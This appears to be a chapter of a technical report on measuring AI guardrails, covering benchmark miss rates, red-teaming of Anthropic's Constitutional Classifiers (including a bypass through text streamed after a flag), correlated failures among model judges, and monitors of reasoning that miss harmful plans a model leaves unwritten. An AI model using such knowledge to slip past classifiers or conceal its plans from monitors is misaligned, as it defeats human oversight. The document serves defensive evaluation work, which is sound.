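A public benchmark is a good way to compare products because anyone can run its published test cases. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), who had no guardrail of their own to sell, compared 33 systems from 17 developers in *BELLS-O*. They tested filters for users' requests on 1,100 harmful samples in eleven categories and 300 harmless ones, and two of them approved every sample. The best systems caught 93% to 96% of the harmful requests, reducing the number that got through by a factor of roughly 14 to 25, with low false-alarm rates. Specialised guardrails did as well as general-purpose models and ran about five times as fast, but the general-purpose models usually did better on disguised requests.

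The results were better than those of a year earlier, when *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) tested five commercial products and judged none good enough for high-stakes use.

Waibl and colleagues left out borderline cases, so their figures apply only to clearly harmful and clearly harmless requests. With 300 harmless samples, even a result with no false alarms would only show a false-alarm rate below about 1%. In their separate test of output filters, they did not verify factual claims such as the lethal dose of a cough syrup, because they regard the filter's job as recognising harmful content, not checking facts. A good score on that test is therefore no evidence that a filter would detect a dose ten times too large.

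They also warn against scoring guardrails with benchmarks designed for language models. Researchers often found the prompts in those benchmarks by searching for wording that worked on a particular model, so a guardrail's score partly reflects that model's weaknesses.

Guardrail scores can fall sharply on unfamiliar prompts. Young ran ten public guardrail models on 1,300 prompts from published collections and 145 prompts written for the study. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B did best overall, missing 18% of the harmful prompts and flagging 8.8% of the harmless ones. Its accuracy was 91.0% on the published prompts but only 33.8% on the new ones. Accuracy combines misses with false alarms, but the reported totals allow a rough estimate of the misses alone. By that estimate, the model missed 9% to 10% of the published harmful prompts and 64% to 71% of the new ones, so its risk reduction factor fell from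 about 10 to about 1.5.

The true fall may be smaller. The new prompts reflect the study's assumptions about what would get past a guardrail, and some of the "harmful" examples look innocent, such as a supplier asking how to access a vendor database. A guardrail may be right to allow this question. Young suspects that developers had trained some models on the published prompts but acknowledges that the results do not prove it.

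Young recommends judging guardrails mainly by how well they hold up on new prompts. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B would rank first on that measure, because its accuracy fell by only 6.5 percentage points. But it had little accuracy to lose, since in the overall results it missed half of the harmful prompts and flagged a third of the harmless ones. Elsewhere in the paper, these rates are 12.5% and 25.7% respectively. In 11% of cases, the model answered the prompt as a chatbot would instead of returning a verdict.

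The miss rate also depends on the kind of harm. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested Meta's Llama Guard 3, which Young's study also included, on a curated set of policy violations and on instructions planted in material for an AI agent to read.

| Test of Llama Guard 3 (8B) | Harmful cases missed | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| *What Can Be Enforced?*, curated violations | 15% | 9% |
| *What Can Be Enforced?*, instructions planted for an agent | 46% | 10% |
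| Young, all prompts | 78% | 3% |

Differences in setup may explain part of the gap between the first and last rows. Still, a supplier could truthfully quote any of these miss rates. *Poly-Guard* (2025) found a similar spread for Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail, which caught 80% of harmful cases in one area and 27% in another. A buyer can use a benchmark to narrow the choice to a few products, but still has to test them on the hazard in the specification.

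### A filter for mental health crises

Some developers test on a single hazard. In *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025), Nelson, Wong and colleagues evaluated a filter from the health company Verily that screens users' messages for signs of suicide risk, abuse, psychosis and other crises. They had language models write 900 crisis messages and 900 others, and two clinicians labelled them all. They also used 794 messages from a dataset published by NVIDIA, half of them about crises, and ran two general-purpose guardrails for comparison.

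| Guardrail | Verily's messages: crises missed | Verily's messages: false alarms | NVIDIA's messages: crises missed | NVIDIA's messages: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verily | 9 of 900 (1.0%) | 7 of 900 (0.8%) | 1.8% | 14.1% |
| OpenAI | 523 of 900 (58%) | 1 of 900 (0.1%) | 11.8% | 10.1% |
| NVIDIA | 217 of 900 (24%) | 220 of 900 (24%) | 9.3% | 11.4% |

Nine misses in 900 is a miss rate of 1%, which suggests a factor of 100. The published confidence interval allows for a miss rate of up to 1.9%, which would give a factor of about 53. Either would be an excellent result for a learned guardrail. A filter designed for one hazard plausibly does better on that hazard than a general filter does. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the other two products, because they were not designed to cover all of Verily's crisis categories.

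The test messages were also fairly easy. About 91% of the crisis messages stated the danger outright, and the non-crisis messages were about things like appointments, insurance and test results. A harder test of false alarms would include people who are sad or angry but in no danger. The false-alarm rate rose from 0.8% to 14.1% on NVIDIA's messages.

The false-alarm rate matters a lot when crises are rare. If 2% of messages come from people in crisis, Nelson and colleagues calculate that about 72% of the filter's alarms would be genuine at the lower false-alarm rate. The same calculation gives only about one in eight at the higher rate. They conclude that a person has to review the alarms, and they say the filter still needs validation on patient data because none of the messages came from real users.

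### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published some of the most extensive tests of a guardrail in commercial use. Its Constitutional Classifiers check conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company trains them on artificial examples generated from written rules about what is allowed.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested two versions of a guardrail. They offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get a model protected by the first version to answer ten forbidden questions. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,700 hours trying. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the first version also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it impractical.

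A model protected by the second version blocked more than 95% of 5,681 automatically generated attempts of kinds that the developers had kept out of the classifiers' training. On 5,000 real conversations, these classifiers raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points. The impressive red-teaming result and the low false-alarm rate therefore come from different versions.

An assessor also has to separate the classifiers' effect from the model's own refusals. Without the classifiers, the model blocked 14% of the attempts and 86% succeeded. With them, fewer than 5% succeeded, so the classifiers reduced successful attempts by a factor of at least 17. Dividing 100% by 5% would give 20, but would wrongly include attempts the model refuses without the classifiers.

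One participant in the first test seemed to have bypassed the system completely. Sharma and colleagues traced the result to the surrounding software, which could keep sending text for up to 128 tokens (word fragments) after a classifier had flagged it. The safety function as a whole had failed even though the classifier had detected the harmful text, and a test of the classifier alone would not have revealed this failure.

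In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran the successor system on live traffic for a month in shadow mode, in which a guardrail flags queries without acting on them. It flagged 0.05% of queries. In about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, red-teamers found one serious gap, a technique that got substantial answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

Red-teamers had found 13 such gaps in 695,000 attempts on the previous generation. The new system's rate is much lower, but it is based on a single gap. If the new system were no better than the old one, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 gaps on average, with about a 12% chance of producing at most one. The improvement is therefore likely but not certain, especially since the researchers changed the questions and payments between tests.

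### Red-teaming, live traffic and samples of real use

Red-teamers choose each attempt based on earlier results, dropping what fails and refining what works, so their attempts are neither independent nor a sample of ordinary use. The number of attempts also depends on working style, since one person may send a hundred slight variations while another thinks for an hour and sends one. One gap in 198,000 attempts therefore does not imply a miss probability of one in 198,000.

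The time it takes to find a gap is a more useful measure, because it indicates how much effort a determined person needs. The gap in Anthropic's newest system took 30 hours to find. Such a figure applies only to people with similar skills, tools and incentives. For example, nobody in the bounty programme found a technique that worked on all the questions against an intermediate version of the classifiers, but Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that outside experts did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

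Replaying live traffic uses the real mix of inputs, so it is the best way to estimate how often a guardrail will interrupt ordinary users. Anthropic's replay flagged 0.05% of queries, and the share that were false alarms may be lower because some of the flags may have been correct. Nobody labelled the other 99.95%, so the replay can't be used to estimate the miss rate. Ordinary traffic also contains few users determined to misuse the model. If one conversation in a million is a serious attempt to get help with a weapon, a sample of 5,000 has about a 0.5% chance of containing one.

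Labelling a sample of what the guardrail allowed helps only when the guardrail often has something to block. Suppose a pharmacist reads 10,000 drafts that the medicines check allowed and finds nothing dangerous. At a million answers a year, this shows only, with 95% confidence, that no more than about 300 dangerous answers get through each year, when the target is one. Such a sample could still reveal a badly broken check.

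A labelled sample of real demands, kept from the developers until the final test, comes closest to meeting the formula's assumptions. The operator of a busy public chatbot that receives harmful requests every day could collect 299 of them fairly quickly. The medicines company would need about three million drafts to collect as many dangerous ones, and some way of finding them without relying on the check itself. It will probably have to supplement the few real cases with drafts written by pharmacists, and admit that these represent the mistakes pharmacists expect a model to make.

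None of these samples covers people who deliberately try to defeat the check. The owner needs to use red-teaming to test against the separate target for deliberate demands, and report the hours spent and the techniques found. The owner should not average that result with the miss rate for accidental demands.

### Errors in the yardstick

A test result also depends on whether the labels are right. Suppose 5% of the drafts labelled "dangerous" are in fact safe. A perfect check would allow them, and the tester would record a miss rate of 5%. In a test of 299 drafts, that is 15 apparent misses, as many as in the example above, so nobody could show a miss probability of 0.01 with such labels.

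Error rates of this size do occur. In Nelson and colleagues' study, two clinicians reviewed NVIDIA's 794 messages and changed 55 of the labels (6.9%).

Experts also disagree with each other. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026), a study of guardrails for mental health chatbots, two raters agreed on 80 of 94 items, which included whether each reply dealt properly with crisis resources such as helplines. Their kappa was 0.589, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Replacing the first rater's labels with the second's changed the automated judge's measured miss rate on crisis resources by 9.8 percentage points. Raters should disagree less about a hazard that has a written reference, such as an approved dose list.

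Developers often use another language model to label the cases or grade the results, because experts are slow and expensive. In Anthropic's first test, a language model compared each answer with a list of expected points. Sharma and colleagues found that some participants scored well with very long answers that were much less useful than their scores implied, so the grader probably made the guardrail look worse than it was. A grader can also make a guardrail look better than it is. For example, if the grader labels a dangerous dose as safe, the case is never counted as a demand. This is especially likely when the grader and the guardrail make the same mistakes.

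Contamination occurs when test cases have also served as training data. NVIDIA trained its guardrail partly on messages from the dataset that Nelson and colleagues used for their second test. The guardrail missed 9.3% of the crises in that test, compared with 24% on Verily's messages, though the two sets differ in other ways. A buyer can rarely inspect the training data, so the safest precaution is to write new cases and keep them off the internet.

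The developers can also fit the guardrail to the test without training on it, for example by choosing the threshold that gives the best score. Sharma and colleagues chose their thresholds to catch as many attempts as possible in their own collection while limiting false alarms. The 5,681 held-out attempts belong to that collection, so they may have influenced the choice of threshold even though they were not used in training. Cunningham and colleagues combined pairs of classifiers using the weights that let the fewest attacks through on the test set, which makes the resulting figures somewhat optimistic. The effect was probably small for their best pair, because equal weights did nearly as well.

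The owner of the medicines assistant can avoid most of these errors by having two pharmacists label every draft independently, settling disagreements before the check runs, and setting the threshold on a separate set of drafts. If the check then misses 15 drafts, the pharmacists may want to review those labels. They should also review a random sample of the 284 drafts it caught, without being told which drafts were caught and which were missed, because if they corrected only the misses, every correction would make the check look better.

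## Checking that the guardrail does not fail together with the model

Suppose the test shows that the medicines check misses one dangerous draft in ten, when the target is one in a hundred. The owner has a second check that also misses one in ten and proposes to run every draft through both. Multiplying the two rates gives one in a hundred, which meets the target. But the multiplication is valid only if the second check is no more likely to miss the dangerous drafts that the first check missed than to miss other dangerous drafts.

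### Two checks that each miss one in ten

Some causes defeat both checks at once. If a patient's record gives the wrong weight, for example, both will compare the dose with the wrong limit. Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, a study of protection systems at the Large Hadron Collider, gives an illustrative formula for such cases:

joint miss = q_cc + (1 − q_cc) × q₁ × q₂

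Here q_cc is the chance that a common cause defeats both checks, and q₁ and q₂ are the chances that the first and second checks miss when no common cause is present.

Suppose half of each check's misses have a common cause, so that q_cc is 0.05. Each check still misses 0.1 in total, so 0.1 = 0.05 + 0.95 × q₁. That makes q₁ about 0.0526, and q₂ is the same. Together the checks miss

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0526 × 0.0526 ≈ 0.053

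or 5.3% of dangerous drafts. The risk reduction factor is 19 instead of 100, and at 100 demands a year about five dangerous answers reach patients instead of one.

Nearly all of the 5.3% comes from the common cause. A third check with the same weakness would bring the figure down only to about 5.0%, and no number of such checks could raise the factor above 20. Even a little sharing is enough to miss the target:

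| Share of each check's misses with a common cause | Drafts that both miss | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 100 |
| 5% | 1.4% | 71 |
| 10% | 1.8% | 55 |
| 50% | 5.3% | 19 |
| All | 10% | 10 |

Half is a plausible share for software. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022) estimates that, in one digital safety system for a nuclear plant, 4.5% of hardware failures and 42.9% of software failures would have a common cause. These figures are informed judgements, based on grading the design on eight factors, such as separation and testing.

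Assuming independence is sometimes pessimistic. In the example, the chance that at least one of the two checks misses is 19% if they are independent but only 14.7% if half of their misses coincide. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) proves that when failures tend to coincide, the independence calculation understates the chance that both parts fail and overstates the chance that any part fails. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) says that correlated failures make safety estimates based on independence too pessimistic. That is true of the design in that paper, in which three layers guard against different dangers and all three have to work. For two checks on the same draft, where only one has to catch the error, such estimates are too optimistic.

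### How often language models miss the same cases

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested the multiplication on actions that an AI agent might propose, such as deleting a database. A guardrail should block 560 of the 1,119 labelled actions. Yang checked the actions using a layer of 174 fixed text rules and four language models acting as judges.

| Pair of checks | Missed by each alone | Expected if independent | Missed by both |
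|---|---|---|---|
| Two language models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |
| Fixed rules and a language model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |

The pair of language models gave almost the same results as the invented checks that share half of their misses. The rules and the language model behaved as if they were independent.

Yang also calculates how many independent layers would give the same joint miss rate, by dividing the logarithm of that rate by the logarithm of the geometric mean of the layers' individual miss rates. For the two models above, ln(0.052) ÷ ln(0.105) is about 1.3, so the second model added about a third of an independent layer. Across all the pairs, and counting a referral to a human as a miss, two models were equivalent to 1.2 to 1.4 independent layers, and the rules plus one model were equivalent to about 1.9 to 2.1.

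A check's own miss rate was a poor guide to its value as a second check. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but they caught none of the dangerous actions that any three of the judges had all missed. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of the dangerous actions by itself but caught a few that three judges had all missed.

The rules had two advantages in this test. Their developers had adjusted them using two of the three collections of actions, and on the third they missed 52.9%. Also, nobody was trying to get past them, whereas an attacker who has read the rules can write a command that matches none of them. Yang's result is therefore good evidence for combining different kinds of check against accidents, but much weaker evidence for doing so against attacks.

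Larger panels of language models show the same effect. Researchers often convert a panel of *n* judges into a number of independent votes:

independent votes = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

where *r* is the average correlation between the judges' errors, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for judges that always err together. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), *r* was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one.

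Using different model families helps somewhat. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic product labelling, found an average correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. By the formula, two judges from the same family are worth 1.3 independent votes, and two from different families are worth 1.5. The overlap can be greater in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Surprising events make some correlation unavoidable in forecasting, but they affect people too.

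Taking a vote among several models doesn't reliably solve the problem. The panel in *SynthAVE* outperformed each of its members, but in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong mostly chose the same wrong answer and could outvote those that were right. The owner of the medicines assistant could avoid this by withholding a draft whenever either check flags it, though the false alarms from the two checks would then add up.

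Models may also miss the same cases because those cases are hard. Difficulty accounted for between 32% and 62% of the overlap between the judges, depending on how Yang measured difficulty and counted misses. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) found a larger role for difficulty when it compared seven defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals. Running the same attack twice on an undefended model gave results with a correlation of 0.62, and no pair of defences was measurably more alike than that. For pairs that did not include the guard classifier, the difficulty of each request explained 71% of the association. The guard classifier also provided nearly all of the protection. It cut the attack's success rate from 74% to 3%, while five of the other six defences made no measurable difference.

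The remedy depends on why the checks fail together, though the cause makes no difference to the joint miss rate. If two checks share a flaw from their common supplier, replacing one of them may help. If the drafts are hard for any language model to check, the owner needs a different method or better information.

The owner can measure how much the two checks' misses overlap by running both on the same 299 dangerous drafts from the earlier test. Each should miss about 30. If they fail independently, about three drafts will get past both, and if half of their misses have a common cause, about 16 will. Better still, the owner can test the pair as a single part. If the pair lets none of the 299 through, it passes the earlier test, and the owner doesn't have to assume that the checks fail independently.

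### What the check shares with the assistant

The check can also fail together with the assistant. The assistant's mistakes create the demands, so the *p* in *h* = *d* × *p* has to be the check's miss probability on those mistakes. Suppose the check misses 1% of dangerous drafts written by pharmacists, but ten of the assistant's 100 dangerous drafts a year contain an outdated children's dose that the check's model also learned. The check lets all ten through. If it also misses 1% of the other 90, about 11 dangerous answers a year reach patients, instead of the one expected from the 1% rate.

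There is good evidence that models learn the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed, which suggests that better models will not automatically be more independent. These figures count only questions that both models got wrong, so they do not measure how often two models fail together. When the researchers used one model to mark another's answers, it accepted wrong answers that matched its own, and so it overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself.

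In *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that a robot's guardrail should share no parameters, training objectives or optimisation procedures with the model that plans the robot's actions, and as little training data and as few safety labels as possible. They admit this is hard to ensure if the guardrail is also a large general-purpose model, because models from different companies can share training data, design choices and evaluation methods.

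For the medicines assistant, the owner can go through seven things that the check and the assistant might share, and test each one:

| Shared | How it can defeat the check | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | The check accepts a wrong dose that its own model would have given | Put patients' questions to the check's model and count how often it gives the assistant's wrong dose |
| Training data | Both models learned a limit that regulators have since lowered | Test both on medicines whose limits have changed |
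| Input text | A patient writes "my pharmacist has approved this", and it sways both models | Add such claims to questions that lead to dangerous drafts, then repeat with the question hidden from the check |
| Context | The patient's record gives the wrong weight | Enter wrong weights in a trial and count the dangerous drafts that get through |
| Supplier | One update changes both models overnight | Log the model version on every call and rerun a fixed set of drafts after each change |
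| Server | Under heavy load, the assistant answers but the check times out | Slow down and then switch off the check in a trial, and confirm that no dose appears |
| Specification | The approved dose list contains a misprint | Ask a second pharmacist to work out a sample of limits from another source |

The supplier test needs a log because a change in the model version can be almost invisible. Yang requested one model as a judge and received a different version in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those 50, the only sign of the change was the version recorded with each call.

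A shared server is less dangerous than it looks, because after a crash that stops both the assistant and the check, no patient receives an answer.

A wrong specification is the hardest error to detect, because every draft and check will match the misprinted list. Running more drafts through the check cannot reveal the error, so the owner has to compare the list with something outside the system.

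Two checks can also depend on the same mechanism to act on their decisions. Sakharov describes how the Large Hadron Collider can detect a developing fault from electrical measurements, the position of the particle beam and beam losses. These signals are physically different, but the systems that read them may all depend on the same equipment to dump the beam. Similarly, a text rule and a language model may both rely on the same code to withhold the draft.

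### Three reviewers with the same wrong evidence

In *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, He and Yu (2026) examined whether three different AI models are safer reviewers than three copies of one model. They simulated reviewers voting on risky changes to computer systems, where a change went ahead if at least two of the three approved it. In each faulty run, the simulation corrupted one source of evidence.

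| Reviewers | Unsafe changes approved, two of three votes needed | Unsafe changes approved, all three votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, shared evidence | 97.3% | 74.4% |
| Different models, shared evidence | 96.8% | 72.7% |
| Same model, separate evidence | 6.7% | 0.1% |
| Different models, separate evidence | 6.7% | 0.1% |

If corrupted evidence misleads each reviewer 94% of the time, it will mislead at least two out of three about 99% of the time, which explains the first column. Adding reviewers makes this worse. In the simulation, seven reviewers with shared evidence approved every unsafe change when four votes were enough. When three reviewers have separate evidence, the fault reaches only one of them, and the other two can outvote it.

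He and Yu's example is a proposal to delete a copy of a database. A monitoring service wrongly reports that nobody is using it, while the network records and the database's own status page show active users. Three models that read only the monitoring service would all receive the same false report. If each reads a different source, two of them will see the active users and can object. The reviewers with separate evidence also disagreed in 91% of cases, compared with 26% for those with shared evidence, and an operator could treat such disagreement as a warning that one of the sources is wrong.

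However, He and Yu simulated the reviewers as random draws with failure rates they had chosen, rather than using real language models. Their comparison also left out faults shared by a whole model family, so it was bound to find that changing models made almost no difference. The simulation shows how a shared source defeats a vote, but not how often real models would accept the false report. He and Yu have prepared 120 tasks to test that, but leave the test to later work.

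The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 lists ways to make duplicate AI parts differ, such as using separate teams, labelling rules, training data, sensors and hardware. It then allows developers to argue, partly from simulation, that the parts have no common-cause failures. That argument also has a limit, because a simulation contains only the common causes that someone thought to include.

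For the medicines check, a second source could be a weight that the patient enters just before asking. The software would compare it with the recorded weight and withhold the dose if the two differed by more than a few kilograms. This would protect patients from an outdated record better than a second language model that reads the same record.

### Monitors that read the model's own reasoning

A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning depends on that model in a more basic way, because the model writes the text being checked. It is like a safety switch on a tank that takes its reading from the ordinary gauge, and so fails when the gauge does. If the model forms a harmful plan without writing it down, the monitor will miss it, however accurately it reads the text.

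Let *w* be the share of harmful plans that appear in the notes, and *m* the share of those that the monitor overlooks. The total miss probability is

*p* = (1 − *w*) + *w* × *m*

Suppose the monitor misses 5% of the harmful plans that appear in the model's notes. If 95% of harmful plans appear there, *p* is just under 0.10 and the risk reduction factor is about 10. If a new version of the model writes down only 80% of its harmful plans, *p* rises to 0.24 and the factor falls to about 4, even though the monitor has not changed.

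In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor. An operator who measured a monitor's miss rate on an earlier model cannot assume that the rate holds for a new one.

Measuring *w* is difficult because nobody can count the plans a model never wrote down. Testers can get an indication by planting hints that change the model's answers and checking how often its notes mention them. They would have to repeat this for every version of the model. Even then, the model may write down harmful plans less reliably than it mentions harmless hints.

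An action gate doesn't have this dependence, since it reads the command the agent is about to run. A command to delete the patient database looks the same whatever the notes contain. The gate acts later, though, and it cannot detect a harmful plan whose steps are each permitted.

### A simple function that limits a complex one

Designers can put a simple conventional function around a complex one instead of making two complex parts independent. TR 5469 calls this a supervision function, and some engineers call it a safety cage. In the basic version, a function without AI calculates the acceptable range of outputs for each input and keeps the AI's output within it. The AI can then be as complex as its designers like, because the safety argument relies on the function that limits it.

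The range has to leave the AI some choice. If the limiter allowed the medicines assistant only one dose for each patient, the assistant would be no more useful than a printed table. But a wide range prevents only gross mistakes, so the designers have to decide how much usefulness to give up to prevent smaller ones.

Limiting the output is not enough for a machine that takes time to respond. A robot arm keeps moving for a moment after the command to stop, so the supervision function has to intervene while the arm is still at a safe distance. Engineers can calculate the states from which a conventional controller could keep the machine safe, and design the system to switch to that controller before the machine leaves those states. The Bureau of Indian Standards text notes that these calculated regions are typically conservative, so the machine will sometimes stop unnecessarily.

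Aviation engineers call the approach run-time assurance, and ASTM, an American standards body, describes it in standard practice F3269. A complex function controls the aircraft in normal conditions. A simpler monitor detects when the aircraft is approaching a safety limit, and a switch gives control to a simple backup, such as one that levels the wings and climbs. The developers have to show that the monitor, the switch and the backup work, but they need much less evidence about the complex function.

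Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture*, built a prototype of this kind for a robot that works beside people. Their system used a language model only at the design stage, to help turn a machinery standard into a precise rule. While the robot runs, ordinary code applies the rule:

distance to the person ≥ maximum speed × reaction time + 1.5 × braking distance

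In an invented example with an approach speed of 2 metres per second, a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and a braking distance of 0.2 metres, the robot stops if the person is less than half a metre away.

The rule is simple, but it relies on a neural network to estimate the distance from camera images. Huang and colleagues use two identical computers so that one can take over if the other fails. If both run the same network, they may both overlook a person half hidden behind a pallet. The second computer protects against random hardware faults, but not against an error in the shared network, which would be a common cause of failure in both computers.

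Robots that follow spoken or written instructions need more than distance limits. Kim, Chen and colleagues point out that a physical filter cannot detect when handing over a knife is dangerous, while a language model that could detect this is too slow to prevent a collision. They propose two gates, one that rejects unsuitable plans and another that enforces physical limits on every movement. In their illustration, a child walks in while a robot is carrying a hot pan. If a gate only rejected the plan, the robot would be left holding the pan. Instead, the gates increase the robot's minimum distance from the child from the usual 0.3 metres to one metre, and the robot slows down and puts the pan somewhere else. This is an argued example, not a test result, and it works only if the learned part recognises the child and the hot pan.

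RoboGuard, a guardrail for robots controlled by language models, also turns safety rules into limits on actions. According to Bensalem and colleagues, it uses information about the robot's surroundings to express the rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "never enter the kitchen while the stove is on". Software can check such a rule exactly, but the result can still be wrong if the rule was mistranslated or the information about the stove is incorrect. Bensalem and colleagues recommend deriving movement limits from a physical model that shares no parameters with the language model. Their weaker alternative is to use a different language model for each layer, which is weaker because the models share much of their training data and all the layers work from the same plan.

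### Hazards without a measurable limit

A supervision function needs a quantity it can measure, a limit for that quantity and a safe state it can reach in time. For the robot, these are distance, a minimum distance and stopping. Doses also suit this approach, because code can compare milligrams per day with the approved list and withhold the draft. Many other language hazards have no measurable quantity, and some have no safe state either.

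A worried parent who has found an open packet might ask "How much paracetamol is dangerous?", and so might someone who is thinking of suicide. No measurement of the text can distinguish the two. A refusal could delay treatment for the child, while an answer could help the other person take an overdose. Ending the conversation is not clearly safe either, because it might cut the user off from the only person or service they are talking to.

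Timing causes a further difficulty. A supervision function can stop a robot arm halfway, but nobody can take back a sentence once the user has read it. Harm may also build up over several harmless-looking answers, none of which crosses a limit on its own, for instance if someone asks for the steps of a dangerous procedure one at a time.

Designers can sometimes create a limit or a safe state by changing the product. An email agent could hold each message for ten minutes so that a person or a slower check can still cancel it. An agent that manages files could archive them instead of deleting them, so that mistakes can be undone. Ordinary code could enforce a daily spending limit on a purchasing agent. Such changes work best for agents, because their actions pass through software that the company controls. They do little for hazards that arise from what a user reads or believes.

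The medicines company can combine its plain-code dose check with a language model that reads the whole answer. The two methods differ enough that their misses may be nearly independent on doses both examine, as they were for Yang's rules and judges. But both take the patient's weight from the same record. If each misses 10% of dangerous drafts, including one in 200 that a wrong weight hides from both, the pair misses 1.4% and falls short of the target. Correcting the weights would then help more than adding a third check.

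## Deciding how much to rely on an unqualified safety function

The check on the medicines assistant catches most dangerous drafts but has no clear route to qualification, so its owner has to decide how much risk reduction to claim for it in the safety argument. Chemical plant owners face the same problem with thousands of alarms and interlocks (devices that block or stop an operation under set conditions) that were not developed to a functional safety standard. They generally claim a risk reduction factor of at most ten for such a function, and regulators expect them to manage it properly to claim even that.

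### Where the limit of ten comes from

The British guidance on these functions is HSE's *Management of instrumented systems providing safety functions of low / undefined safety integrity*, which engineers call OG46. It covers functions of low integrity, which reduce risk by a factor of ten or less, and functions of undefined integrity, whose owners have not finished assessing the risk. Even without a finished assessment, inspectors treat a system as a safety function if its action could help prevent an event that might seriously harm people or the environment. Most AI guardrails would count as undefined, because their owners never worked out how much risk reduction was needed. HSE gives no figure for undefined functions, so owners can treat a factor of ten as an upper limit but can't assume it by default.

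The process-industry standard, IEC 61511, limits the credit for a plant's ordinary control system in the same way. In *What is Good Practice for the Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems*, a conference paper about the Ineos chlorine works at Runcorn in England, Wood reports that the standard allows a factor of up to ten even for a control system not designed to it. Singapore's Ministry of Manpower sets the same limit in its *Guidelines on Safety Instrumented Systems in Major Hazards Installations* (2020), which refer to the standard's second edition, from 2016. In Singapore, an owner can claim more only if the system also meets the standard's requirements for higher performance. The same rule applies to equipment older than the standard, which must first be assessed and verified against it.

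The ceiling of ten is where SIL 1 begins, and from there upwards the standard requires evidence about design, testing and management. Without a ceiling, an owner could claim SIL 1 performance without doing the work SIL 1 requires. None of these documents derives the number from failure records.

Ordinary equipment still deserves some credit, because it usually works. At Runcorn, the low-integrity functions tend to use the same types of sensor and valve as the SIL 1 functions, so Wood expects similar rates of random failure. He calculates an average miss probability of about 0.002 for one level sensor that technicians would test only with a built-in button every two years and replace after twenty. That would reduce risk by a factor of roughly 500, but the site would rely on the function for a factor of no more than ten. The difference allows for whatever the calculation omits, such as a stuck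 valve, a wrong setting or a design error that nobody looked for.

The limit also helps owners decide where to focus their effort. The Runcorn site had classified 4,460 protective systems, of which 3,200 were below SIL 1. After an HSE inspector asked for a consistent approach to testing them, the engineers reviewed the list and found that about 1,300 were useful for running the plant but not needed to reduce risk. That left some 1,900 to manage as low-integrity safety functions. A company with forty filters and monitors around its AI systems might find that its safety argument relies on only five.

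### HSE's eight provisions applied to a guardrail

HSE expects owners of low and undefined functions to meet eight provisions. The interpretations for guardrails in this table are not HSE's.

| HSE's provision | Meaning for a guardrail | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Competent people | Its owner understands both the hazard and the ways in which models fail | Names, training, and a list of who may change the threshold |
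| A clear, precise and unambiguous specification | The hazard, demand, response and target are in writing before testing starts | The specification, and two reviewers' labels for the same 50 drafts |
| Independence from the control function wherever reasonably practicable | It shares as little as possible with the model it checks | A list of everything shared, with a test or a reason for each item |
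| Accurate, controlled documentation of parts and settings | Model version, instructions, threshold, timeout and blocking code are on record | A diagram and settings file that match the running system |
| Periodic inspection | Someone looks for unexpected changes in the running system | Dated comparisons with the approved settings |
| Periodic maintenance | Someone renews reference lists and replaces model versions before the supplier withdraws them | Suppliers' notices and the action taken on each |
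| Periodic testing for dangerous undetected faults | Known dangerous drafts go through the whole live chain | Dated results with every miss, and the reason for the chosen interval |
| Management of change, including access control and backups | Nobody can change the model, instructions or threshold without a review and a new test | The change log, the access list and a trial restoration of an earlier version |

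A company that builds its guardrail on a hosted model can meet most of the provisions by itself, because none of them requires the supplier's training data or development records. The main difficulty is documentation. HSE asks for records of the component parts and their configuration, but the customer may know only the model's version name and nothing about the software the provider runs around it.

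How much independence the phrase "wherever reasonably practicable" requires is open to argument. An assessor can ask what separation would cost. If running the check on a different company's model would add a few euros a day, the owner can hardly call it impracticable. Separating the patient records that both models read may be much harder.

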